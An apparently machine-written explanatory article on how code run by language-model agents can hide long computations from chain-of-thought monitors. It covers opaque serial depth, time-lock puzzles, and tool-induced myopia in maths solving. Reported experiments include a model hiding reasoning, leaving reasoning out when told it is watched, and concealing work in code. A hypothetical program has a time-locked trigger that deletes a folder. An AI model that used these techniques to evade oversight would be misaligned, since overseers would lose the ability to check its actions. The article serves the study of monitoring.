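# Hidden computation in the code that language-model agents write and run

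## Why long reasoning by a language model normally appears in text

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model carries out a task by writing text and using tools. The most general tool is a computer. The model writes a program, other software runs it, and the model reads the output as text. Coding assistants work this way, as do agents that analyse data, solve mathematical problems or probe networks for security flaws.

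People who run language-model agents oversee them partly by reading what they write. Before it acts, a current model usually works through the problem in text, which researchers call its chain of thought. A monitor (a person or a second model) reads that text along with the agent's actions and flags misconduct. This is worth doing because a language model cannot take many steps of reasoning in a row without writing some of them down. But a few lines of code can start billions of steps that appear nowhere in the agent's text, so overseers need to know how far reading, running or testing the code can replace reading the reasoning.

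### Layers and tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network with layers stacked in a fixed order. The model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through the layers. Each layer adjusts every list, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens, an operation called attention. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass, and the next pass starts again at the first layer with the longer text. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives a figure of around 100 layers for today's leading models, but this is a guess because their developers do not publish the number.

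During a forward pass, information moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for an earlier token, but layer 5 cannot use what layer 90 computed for that token. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only through the token the model picks, which joins the text and enters at the first layer in the next pass. A model's context window is the text it can read at one time, including what its tools return.

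In a serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not shorten it. A treasure hunt is serial because each clue gives the location of the next, and a thousand helpers would finish no sooner than one. Adding up a thousand numbers is not serial, because a thousand helpers could add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. A transformer does many calculations in parallel within each layer, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

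In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who work at several AI companies and institutes, describe the chain of thought as working memory in this sense. They believe that current systems have what they call the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the architecture. The second comes from training, because models learn first from enormous amounts of human text and so tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. The architecture does not prevent a model from giving its tokens private meanings.

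Some of the reasoning a model writes is necessary for its task, and some is only habit. Models caught reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is graded to earn a high score without doing the task, have often announced it in their reasoning with phrases like "Let's hack". It is unclear how many of these statements the models needed to write in order to hack. A change in training could weaken the habit of writing out reasoning, but the need should last as long as the task is too hard for the model to do without written steps.

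Korbak and colleagues point out that even when a model needs to reason in text, only some of its reasoning has to appear there, and the incriminating part may be elsewhere. A model could write out the long, harmless part of its reasoning and do the harmful part, if it is short, within its forward passes. The researchers think many of the most severe harms, such as undetected sabotage, likely require extended planning, but they leave the question open.

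### Measuring the limit

The phrase "too many steps for the stack" is vague unless "step" is defined. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a measure from computing theory to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. Counting layers would not be enough, because designers may divide the same computation into different numbers of layers.

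The definition starts from a circuit, a diagram of a calculation in which numbers enter on input wires and pass through simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another even if every gate has its own processor. Many circuits can compute the same function, so a neural network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, with a size at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without the size limit, a long calculation could count as shallow because a huge table of precomputed answers could replace it.

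A circuit's opaque serial depth is the length of its longest path from one node that people can interpret to the next. In an ordinary transformer, these nodes are the tokens it reads and writes.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output takes 9 steps. The first hidden layer takes 2, because each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and changes the result to zero if it is negative (one step). The second hidden layer takes 4, because each neuron multiplies four incoming numbers by weights, all at once (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps), and changes a negative result to zero (one step). The output takes 3, because it multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the products in pairs (two steps).

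Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. They arrived at a depth of 4,490 for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion, both at the longest text the model accepts. These are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit. The length of the text hardly affects them, since doubling it adds only 20 steps to the depth of the largest model. Writing, however, adds depth with every token. A chain of thought of a thousand tokens gives the largest model up to 11.7 million steps in sequence, but with a readable token at least once every 11,662 steps.

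Whether such a limit stops a model from scheming without writing out its reasoning depends on which tasks need deep computation. Complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. This is encouraging because a saboteur would need to plan, but the result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem and gives no figure for a particular model.

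Other architectures would loosen or remove the limit. If a network passes hidden numbers from token to token, its opaque depth grows with the length of the text. If it feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer in place of a token, its opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of silent thinking steps. If it has a lasting memory of uninterpretable numbers that it can read, process and rewrite, neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits its opaque depth.

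All of this depends on a judgement about which nodes people can interpret. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a firmer rule. Roughly, a node counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there and nobody has since widened the range of outputs or changed what kind of data they represent. By their version of the measure, which uses somewhat different gates, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and the figure depends mostly on the number of layers. They accept that, under this rule, a model's measured depth stays the same even if its chain of thought turns into gibberish during training. Low depth therefore shows that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but someone still has to check that the tokens make sense. The measure also leaves out any computer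 that the model reaches through tool calls, which matters a good deal once the model writes programs.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

How much a model can do within the limit has to be measured by experiment, and the results changed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. The institute reports a time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves 50% of the time. The time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI's own tests also found a much larger set of tasks that Astra could do with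 its reasoning switched off, including some that require an immediate number, with no room for working in the answer or in a tool call. A separate test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, found a similar jump on questions that require several linked inferences.

Press reports had suggested that OpenAI was testing a looped design, in which data pass through the same layers several times before the model picks a token. A four-layer network that runs its middle two layers three times does eight layers' worth of work per token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of its present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted by Sheffield and colleagues). That rules out the long loops without text output that worried people most. It is less reassuring about how much depth increased from one model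 to the next. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, and if so, Sheffield and colleagues think depth may have doubled or tripled.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but disputes that its architecture is the reason. In the same statement, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture changes (Chinese translation in 凤凰网, *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and find the public evidence consistent with greater depth playing a significant part. Outsiders cannot determine the cause without knowing the design.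 Whatever the cause, depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing text, and a model can learn to use those steps better.

The decline is well documented. Astra writes shorter chains of thought and leaves incriminating details out of them more often. It can also control what they contain when instructed. When OpenAI asked models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it had been given, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly.

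But a trivia question does not need much reasoning, and the original argument concerns tasks that do. Better evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI gave Astra programming jobs with a secret extra assignment to solve a mathematics problem and hide the answer in the code. Astra normally spends between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens on such problems. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could read everything caught it every time. The monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made its job easier than a real overseer's would be. Still, as the argument from depth predicts, Astra could not hide the work when it needed its chain of thought.

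In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less, and some of the successful attacks contained no reasoning, only tool calls, so anyone reviewing them could read only the commands and the code.

### How a model runs code

When an agent has a code tool, the model writes a program as ordinary tokens, just as it writes a sentence. The surrounding software recognises the program and passes it to an interpreter, which carries out the program's instructions. This usually happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. When the program finishes, the text it printed goes into the context window, and the model continues from there.

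The following program, in the language Python, is short enough to follow by hand:

```python
n, steps = 6, 0
while n != 1: n, steps = (n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1), steps + 1
print(steps)
```

The program starts from the number 6. Until the number reaches 1, the program halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The program counts the steps and prints the count.

These three lines are the source code, the program's text. The program state is the values its variables hold at one moment during a run. At the start `n` is 6 and `steps` is 0; after one step they are 3 and 1, then 10 and 2. An execution trace records what happened during one run. Here it could be the successive values of `n`: 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. In larger programs it might list the functions the program called or its requests to the operating system. The run adds only the printed result, 8,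 to the context window.

Each value of `n` depends on the one before, so the calculation as written is serial. A model that followed these steps in its chain of thought would write the intermediate numbers where a monitor could see them. When the code runs instead, the interpreter holds them in memory and then discards them. Changing the 6 to 27 adds one character to the source but increases the run from 8 steps to 111, with `n` reaching a maximum of 9,232.

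Static analysis means drawing conclusions from a program's text without running it. A careful reader of these lines can tell that the program opens no files, contacts no other computer and prints only a count. The count is harder to find, because the text contains no formula for it and the obvious way to get it is to work through the steps. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing it. Running this one on 6 immediately gives the count for 6, but not the count for 27.

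Both become harder if the author is uncooperative. Obfuscation is rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand, for instance by giving the variables misleading names and testing for even numbers in a roundabout way. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a program, usually active only on a particular input or condition, called its trigger. If the program printed a false count only when it started from 27, no number of runs from 6 would reveal the problem. A reader would probably spot the extra condition in three lines of plain code, but might well miss it in thirty thousand.

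## Repeated squaring: a short program with a very long computation

Repeated squaring is a procedure that can be described in a sentence or two but can take years to carry out. The procedure is to square a number, divide the result by a fixed number n, keep only the remainder, and repeat with that remainder until there have been t squarings in all. Keeping only the remainder is called working modulo n, and n is called the modulus.

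With n = 77 and a start of 2, the first two squarings give 4 and 16, which are already smaller than 77. The square of 16 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. The square of 25 is 625, which leaves 9. The square of 9 is 81, which leaves 4, and from there the sequence repeats: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4. In Python:

```python
x, t, n = 2, 5, 77
for i in range(t): x = x * x % n
print(x)
```

The program prints 4. Changing the 5 to 5 trillion adds twelve characters to the source. The program would then run for days on an ordinary computer and again print a single number.

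### Why more processors do not help

After t squarings, the result is 2 raised to the power 2^t, modulo n. The usual fast way to raise a number to a large power takes about one squaring for each binary digit of the exponent. The exponent 2^t has t + 1 binary digits, so the fast method is the same loop of t squarings. Several processors can share the work of one squaring, because multiplying two long numbers involves many small multiplications, but none can start the next squaring until the current one is finished.

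Nobody has proved that there is no quicker route. *Top 50 cryptogram solved* (Schmeh, 2019) reports only that nobody knows one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the conjecture cryptographers rely on, which is that no method needs noticeably fewer than t steps in sequence, even with a very large number of processors. The conjecture has conditions, for example that n should be the product of two primes of a suitable size, and that the powers of the starting number should not repeat too soon, as the powers of 2 do modulo 77.

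Anyone who knows the two primes, p and q, can take a shortcut. By Euler's theorem, a number raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, as long as the number shares no factor with n. Since 77 is 7 × 11, this power is 6 × 10 = 60, and multiples of 60 in the exponent don't affect the result. After a thousand squarings, the exponent is 2^1000, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. Finding that remainder takes only about ten steps. The result is therefore the same as for 2^16, or 65,536, which leaves 9 modulo 77.

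Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen number with hundreds of digits. A poorly chosen number gives no protection, because it can be factored. *Time Capsule*, by goulov and ice, two contestants in a 2019 hacking competition, describes a puzzle of this kind that they solved by factoring n and applying Euler's theorem.

The author of a program can therefore know a result that its reader cannot compute in time. Suppose a program runs the loop for a day with a modulus of 617 digits, compares the result with a number stored in the source, and deletes a folder if they match. An author who chose the primes knows in advance whether they will match. A reviewer can understand every line and still need a day of computing to find out, however many machines are available. The reviewer could reject the program or demand the factors, which would make it possible to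 get the answer in seconds. A language model would probably need an earlier program to find such primes, and its source would be evidence.

### The LCS35 puzzle

Rivest used this difference between author and reader to lock a time capsule. For the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in 1999, he supplied a puzzle, LCS35, that was meant to keep the capsule shut for another 35 years. Its modulus has 2,048 binary digits, according to The Register (2019), and solvers had to start from 2 and square about 80 trillion times. Rivest explains in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019) that the creator of such a puzzle knows the modulus's prime factors. With them, the same result takes about 2,100 squarings, of which some 46 reduce the exponent and at most 2,047 raise 2 to the power that remains.

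To choose the number of squarings, Rivest had to predict the speed of future computers. A transcript of one of his talks, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, gives his assumptions. He estimated that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings per second and would have taken about 845 years to solve the puzzle at that rate. He expected speeds to rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that.

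Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019, 15 years early. He spent three and a half years computing the answer, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* gives the time as three years and adds that he ran one processor core continuously. Completing 80 trillion squarings in three and a half years requires about 720,000 per second. Rivest's assumptions imply only about 50,000 per second for 2016. His forecast failed because individual squarings became faster than he expected, although they still had to happen one after another.

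Rivest then published a harder puzzle, which has a 3,072-bit modulus and requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as the earlier one (ScienceBlogs, *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle*, 2019). MIT expects it to remain unsolved until at least 2034.

### Squaring with and without written steps

Li and colleagues studied how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute when its number of layers and numerical precision are fixed. If such a transformer has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. It therefore cannot even tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. But with T tokens of chain of thought, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

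In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per token, so each gate gets a fresh pass through the layers. Attention fetches the gate's two input values from the text, and the rest of the layer combines them. The proof shows that suitable networks exist, possibly a different one for each input length, but does not show whether training would find them.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on four problems, including repeated squaring with a prime modulus below 1,000. Some models learned to give the answer immediately, and others learned to write every intermediate remainder first. To check whether the written steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, a third group had to predict the remainders during training but could not read them back. Models that wrote out the remainders could do the task with a single layer. The third group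 did better than the models that answered immediately but worse than those that wrote out the steps, especially when the networks had few layers.

The experiment used an easier problem than LCS35 because its modulus was a prime p, so the shortcut needs only p − 1, which anyone can calculate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions of the conjecture. Their results show that small transformers had trouble learning the task without written steps, but do not prove that the task needs them.

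The table compares the length of the program with the length of a chain of thought that contains every remainder. The figures for the chain are underestimates because they leave out the work of each squaring. Squaring a 617-digit number by the school method takes about 380,000 single-digit multiplications.

| Calculation | Source code | Chain of thought, remainders only | Squarings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
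| n = 77 | 60 characters | 7 digits | 5 |
| LCS35 modulus, stopped early | 700 characters | 617,000 digits | 1,000 |
| LCS35 in full | 700 characters | 49 quadrillion digits | 80 trillion |
| Successor puzzle | 1,000 characters | 67 quintillion digits | 72 quadrillion |

Most of the source code in the last three rows is the modulus. A model could perhaps write out the thousand remainders in the second row, which would fill a long book, but nobody could write or read the chains in the rows below.

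### A formal argument for the value of a code tool

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) turn this comparison into a general argument that a code tool lets a model do things it could not do in text. The second of the argument's two parts applies more directly to repeated squaring.

The first part concerns a model's support, the set of texts it can produce with probability above zero. Earlier theoretical work had concluded that a common kind of reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of texts the model could already produce. Lin and Xu use a stricter definition, in which a text counts only if its probability is at least some threshold ε. They imagine a tool that returns a random string of m bits for each question, always the same string for the same question. A model with the tool can look up the string, but a model without it has to guess, and its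 chance of being right, 2^−m, is below ε for a large enough m. Since a model with the tool can also choose not to use it, Lin and Xu conclude that the tool strictly expands the support.

This proof is about access to information. A model without the imaginary tool has no procedure to follow, however long it thinks, whereas anyone can follow the rule for repeated squaring. The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that a model with the tool can still produce every purely written solution with some probability. If the model usually calls the tool, that probability might be below ε for a particular solution.

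The second part is about length. Lin and Xu group solutions by the algorithm they use, so a loop and a step-by-step description of the same loop count as one strategy. They call a strategy feasible if the model can carry it out within a budget of B tokens, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program, but a written version has to mention each number. The same is true of solving a large system of equations or searching a network. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits and the written version does not.

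The argument assumes that the program's length stays constant as the problem grows, which is nearly right, since a larger t or n adds only digits. It also assumes that computing time doesn't matter. LCS35 therefore counts as feasible because the program is short and prints one number, even though the answer takes years to compute. When a strategy is not feasible in text, a different algorithm may still give the answer, such as the shortcut available to someone who knows the factors of n.

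Lin and Xu trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. One copy could run Python and the other could only write text. On 512 of the hardest problems from a collection of olympiad mathematics, the model with Python solved 51.3% at the first attempt, compared with 35.9% for the model without it. With 256 attempts per problem, they solved 82.0% and 68.4%. The model without Python needed all 256 attempts to match what the other did in eight. Within 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the model without it.

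Some of the gain came on problems that do not look like computing tasks. Another model rated how easily a standard algorithm could solve each problem, and on those it rated least suited to one, the model with Python still led by about 9% after 256 attempts. So the benefit goes beyond arithmetic, although the result comes from one small model and one subject.

In a further experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded the model for using code earlier in its correct answers. On a set of competition problems, the first program then appeared about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000, and the average number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed about the same. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on written reasoning, because a developer could make the same change for ordinary reasons and end up with an agent that does more of its work in code.

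The theory describes the least text an agent needs to write, but many agents write more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that most of the models it examined wrote their longest stretch of reasoning in the first step. It classes using tools only to confirm an answer as one form of waste. Models also wasted effort by switching between tools or writing tool calls in the wrong format.

### The rule and the states

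Written reasoning can list the successive states of a computation, such as 4, 16, 25, 9, without stating the rule that links them, so the reader has to infer it. A reader who saw only these numbers might take them for the squares of 2, 4, 5 and 3. The model might also have memorized the sequence from a textbook. A chain of thought usually explains what the model is doing, but the model doesn't have to follow that explanation.

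Source code, by contrast, shows how each value leads to the next but not the values themselves. The line `x = x * x % n` gives the rule for every step, provided that the interpreter runs the program the reader saw. A reader of the LCS35 program therefore knows what operation happens at step 40 trillion, but not what `x` is at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a related point about their own measure. They say that an interpretable node is a snapshot of part of the computation and does not explain the algorithm, but that a chain of thought often does, because models imitate the way people write out their reasoning.

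How much the missing values matter depends on the program. In repeated squaring they hardly matter, because each is a long number with no meaning beyond its place in the sequence, and the program only prints the last one. They do matter if the program acts on the result, like the one that deletes a folder. In a program that compares plans and discards most of them, the missing values could include the reasons for a choice, which an overseer would look for in a chain of thought.

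### Is the computation opaque?

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between points that people can interpret. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the user decides which points count as interpretable. There are two plausible ways to decide this for a running program, so the same program can have more than one opaque serial depth.

One option is to count only the text that the model writes and reads. The whole run then lies between two interpretable points, so LCS35 has a depth of at least 80 trillion, compared with 11,662 for the largest Gemma 3 model. This accurately describes what a monitor sees, and it matches how Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a lasting memory of uninterpretable numbers. But the measure would then mostly reflect running time, so a long, harmless calculation would look far more opaque than a short program that plans sabotage.

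The other way is to count the program's variables as interpretable at every step, which reduces the depth to that of a single squaring. The argument for this is that a variable has a definite role in the source, and anyone who reruns the program can print its value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use a node to answer questions about the computation, and a well-named variable often passes. But their other test, whether training made the node resemble human writing, makes little sense for values that an interpreter calculates. It also seems generous to call a value interpretable when nobody has looked at it, particularly if the program's author chose a confusing way to store it.

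Sheffield and colleagues avoid the choice by leaving the computer out of the AI system, just as they leave out a person who talks to the model. They count code as output that people can understand, so the code the model writes is a readable point at the edge of the system, and running it adds nothing to the system's depth. They also accept models that write code to modify the weights of other models, as long as the modification passes through something readable, such as the code.

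This boundary suits their purpose of comparing designs before training begins. If the interpreter counted, every model with a code tool would have practically unlimited depth, and the measure could no longer be used to distinguish an ordinary transformer from one that reasons in hidden numbers. For someone overseeing an agent, however, the boundary leaves out a lot. Sheffield and colleagues add to a model's depth when it keeps a memory of uninterpretable numbers and reads it back. They don't count the same kind of memory when it is stored on the computer, as happens when an agent writes one program that saves such numbers to a file and a second that continues from them.

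So even when low depth forces a model to write something down, the model may write a program. The overseer then has to judge from the source code whether the unseen values could affect anything that matters. This is easy for repeated squaring, because the loop has only one variable and that variable has only one possible use.

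## Competition mathematics with a code interpreter: search in place of argument

In mathematics, an answer needs an argument to support it, because a pattern can hold for thousands of cases and then fail. A model that can run code can often find the answer by trying cases, and may then leave out the argument.

### Steps written as code

Researchers began to have language models write their reasoning as programs in 2022, when models often got simple arithmetic wrong. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, called their method program-aided language models. They showed a model a few worked examples and then gave it new problems. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. A program in the same style would be:

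```python
dollars = 23
price_per_bagel = 3
bagels_bought = 5
dollars_left = dollars - bagels_bought * price_per_bagel
print(dollars_left)
```

On a standard set of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex solved 72.0% when it wrote a program and Python did the arithmetic, compared with 65.6% using ordinary written reasoning. These figures are now of historical interest, since leading models get nearly all such problems right.

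This program has no hidden computation and reads much like a written solution, because each line runs once and the variable names show what the numbers mean.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, developed a similar method at about the same time and reported an average gain of around 12%. They argued that text is poorly suited to repetition. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right. Without examples to imitate, the model tended to put its reasoning in comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers and the interpreter ignores. They made the model less likely to write the comment sign, which greatly improved its results but discouraged these notes.

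### One problem, solved by search and by proof

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reproduces an answer that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to a competition problem. The task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The numbers 1 to 6 work, for example, because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5.

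A short program can look for the others:

```python
from itertools import permutations
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n+6))):
        print(n)
```

For each starting number n up to 1,000, the program tries the 720 possible orders of the six numbers until one satisfies the equation or none are left. It prints 1, 2 and 6.

A proof can show that there are no other solutions. If the smallest number is n, the single product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), the product of the two largest numbers. The other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), the smallest total that any four of the numbers can give. This minimum exceeds that maximum by (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is greater than 6, so only the values from 1 to 6 remain possible.

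Six consecutive numbers always include exactly two multiples of 3. If these were in different pairs, two of the three products would be multiples of 3, so the third would have to be one too, but neither of its factors is a multiple of 3. The two multiples of 3 must therefore be paired with each other, which leaves three ways to pair the other four numbers. For n from 1 to 6 this makes 18 cases, few enough to check by hand. Three work: 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5, 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7 and 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11.

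The program is as easy to read as the proof. A reader can see which sets it tests and can rely on its answer up to 1,000. But nothing in the source explains why 1,001 should not work, and raising the limit to a million would leave the same question about larger numbers. A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The proof shows that the solutions stop because the sum of two products outgrows a single product.

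Gemini came very close to this proof. It started with algebra, and one of its cases gave the equation n² − 3n − 18 = 0, whose left side is (n − 6)(n + 3), the same expression as in the proof. Gemini used the equation only to find the solution n = 6. It then used a script for the remaining pairings and concluded that the output "strongly suggests" there are no other solutions. The computation was correct, and the only thing missing was a proof that n cannot be greater than 6. Gemini could have completed the proof by showing that (n − 6)(n + 3) is the smallest possible gap between the two sides and then running a script over six values of n.

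### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this failure tool-induced myopia, meaning that access to a tool leads a model to narrow its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The term applies only when the model has called the tool correctly and the code has run without errors. A model that uses Python for an exact calculation and also gives the necessary derivation does not show tool-induced myopia.

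To measure it, they used GPT-5 to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers checked a sample, and both agreed with about three quarters of GPT-5's choices, so code alone may be enough for some of the problems.

The researchers tested seven models, since replaced by newer ones, on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They counted the correct answers. To assess the reasoning, they had GPT-5 judge which of a model's two solutions had fewer errors and how many steps of a reference solution each one left out. Each pair in the table lists the figure without Python first.

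| Model | Correct answers (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Preferred by the judge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 58.6 / 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 54.4 / 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 49.0 / 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 56.0 / 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 52.7 / 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 54.6 / 45.4 |
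| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 41.3 / 58.6 |

On average, Python raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, while the share of missing steps rose from 46.2% to 48.8%. The rise in missing steps is small, and a missing step is not always a fault, since a good solution may take a different route from the reference. The judge preferred the solutions without Python for five of the seven models. The exceptions were o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained by far the most in accuracy. So reasoning did decline for most of these models, but only modestly.

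The kinds of error changed more consistently. With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes, but nearly all of them made more logical errors, relied on more unsupported assumptions and chose the wrong strategy more often. Solutions with more tool calls also tended to have worse reasoning, but the calls may not be the cause, since harder problems probably prompt more of them.

The researchers themselves also read the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because of this selection, the figure is not the rate for ordinary answers. The weaker models often marked the switch to code with phrases such as "let's verify programmatically". GPT-5 tended to substitute code output for a derivation without comment, which would make the gap harder for a monitor to notice.

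They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. One was a prompt instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions in 52.7% of comparisons with the old ones, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to its level without Python.

The other remedy was to train the model further on pairs of solutions with the same results, so that it learned to prefer the one that gave an argument over the one that relied on the code's output. Its accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, it left out 46.6% of the reference steps instead of 49.9%, and the judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time. A separate model that scores individual steps rated the solutions a little lower than before. Since both solutions in each pair had the same results, this training rewards a fuller written argument, whether or not the model used that argument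 to find the answer. The argument could therefore mislead an overseer who reads it as a record of the model's thinking.

### Reliable arithmetic

Supporters of code tools are right that arithmetic is more trustworthy when Python runs it than when a model writes it out. Gao and colleagues made their word problems harder by replacing one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex solved 61.2% of the harder problems by writing programs and 23.1% by written reasoning. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was almost the same as for the easier version, which suggests that arithmetic caused the failures.

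*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, argues more broadly that reasoning in text gives the surrounding software little to check, while running code produces intermediate states that the software can store and inspect. This is an advantage when someone records the states. But for the search above, the record would be a list of more than 700,000 equations that don't hold, with no reason why the solutions stop at 6.

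The interpreter also cannot detect wrong numbers in a program. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes how a model makes an arithmetic error in its text and copies the wrong value into its next program, which runs without error but gives a wrong answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found other models needlessly recalculating Python's results by hand, and trained them to stop doing this while still checking the code's logic. Checking the logic rather than the arithmetic is sensible for a human reader too, since Python's arithmetic is rarely the source of the mistake.

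### What a program can take over

Some problems can be solved by search alone. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 329 puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to produce an arrangement that meets every constraint or state that none exists. Anyone can check a proposed arrangement without knowing how the model found it. Because the number of arrangements is finite, a complete search can also establish that none works, provided the program encodes the constraints correctly.

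The models could use Python and solvers, which are general-purpose programs that find values satisfying a list of constraints or show that no such values exist. With these tools, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 42.6% to 77.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no budget for extended reasoning, rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, higher than GPT-5.5 without tools. Pati and colleagues conclude that tools substitute for reasoning at the time of answering, though DeepSeek V4 Pro improved only from 39.5% to 41.3%.

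Ordinary programs can take over any thinking that a model is able to specify exactly, including:

- Enumeration, which goes through every case, as with the 720 orders of six numbers.
- Search, which builds a solution piece by piece and backs up at dead ends. In written reasoning, a reader would see the dead ends.
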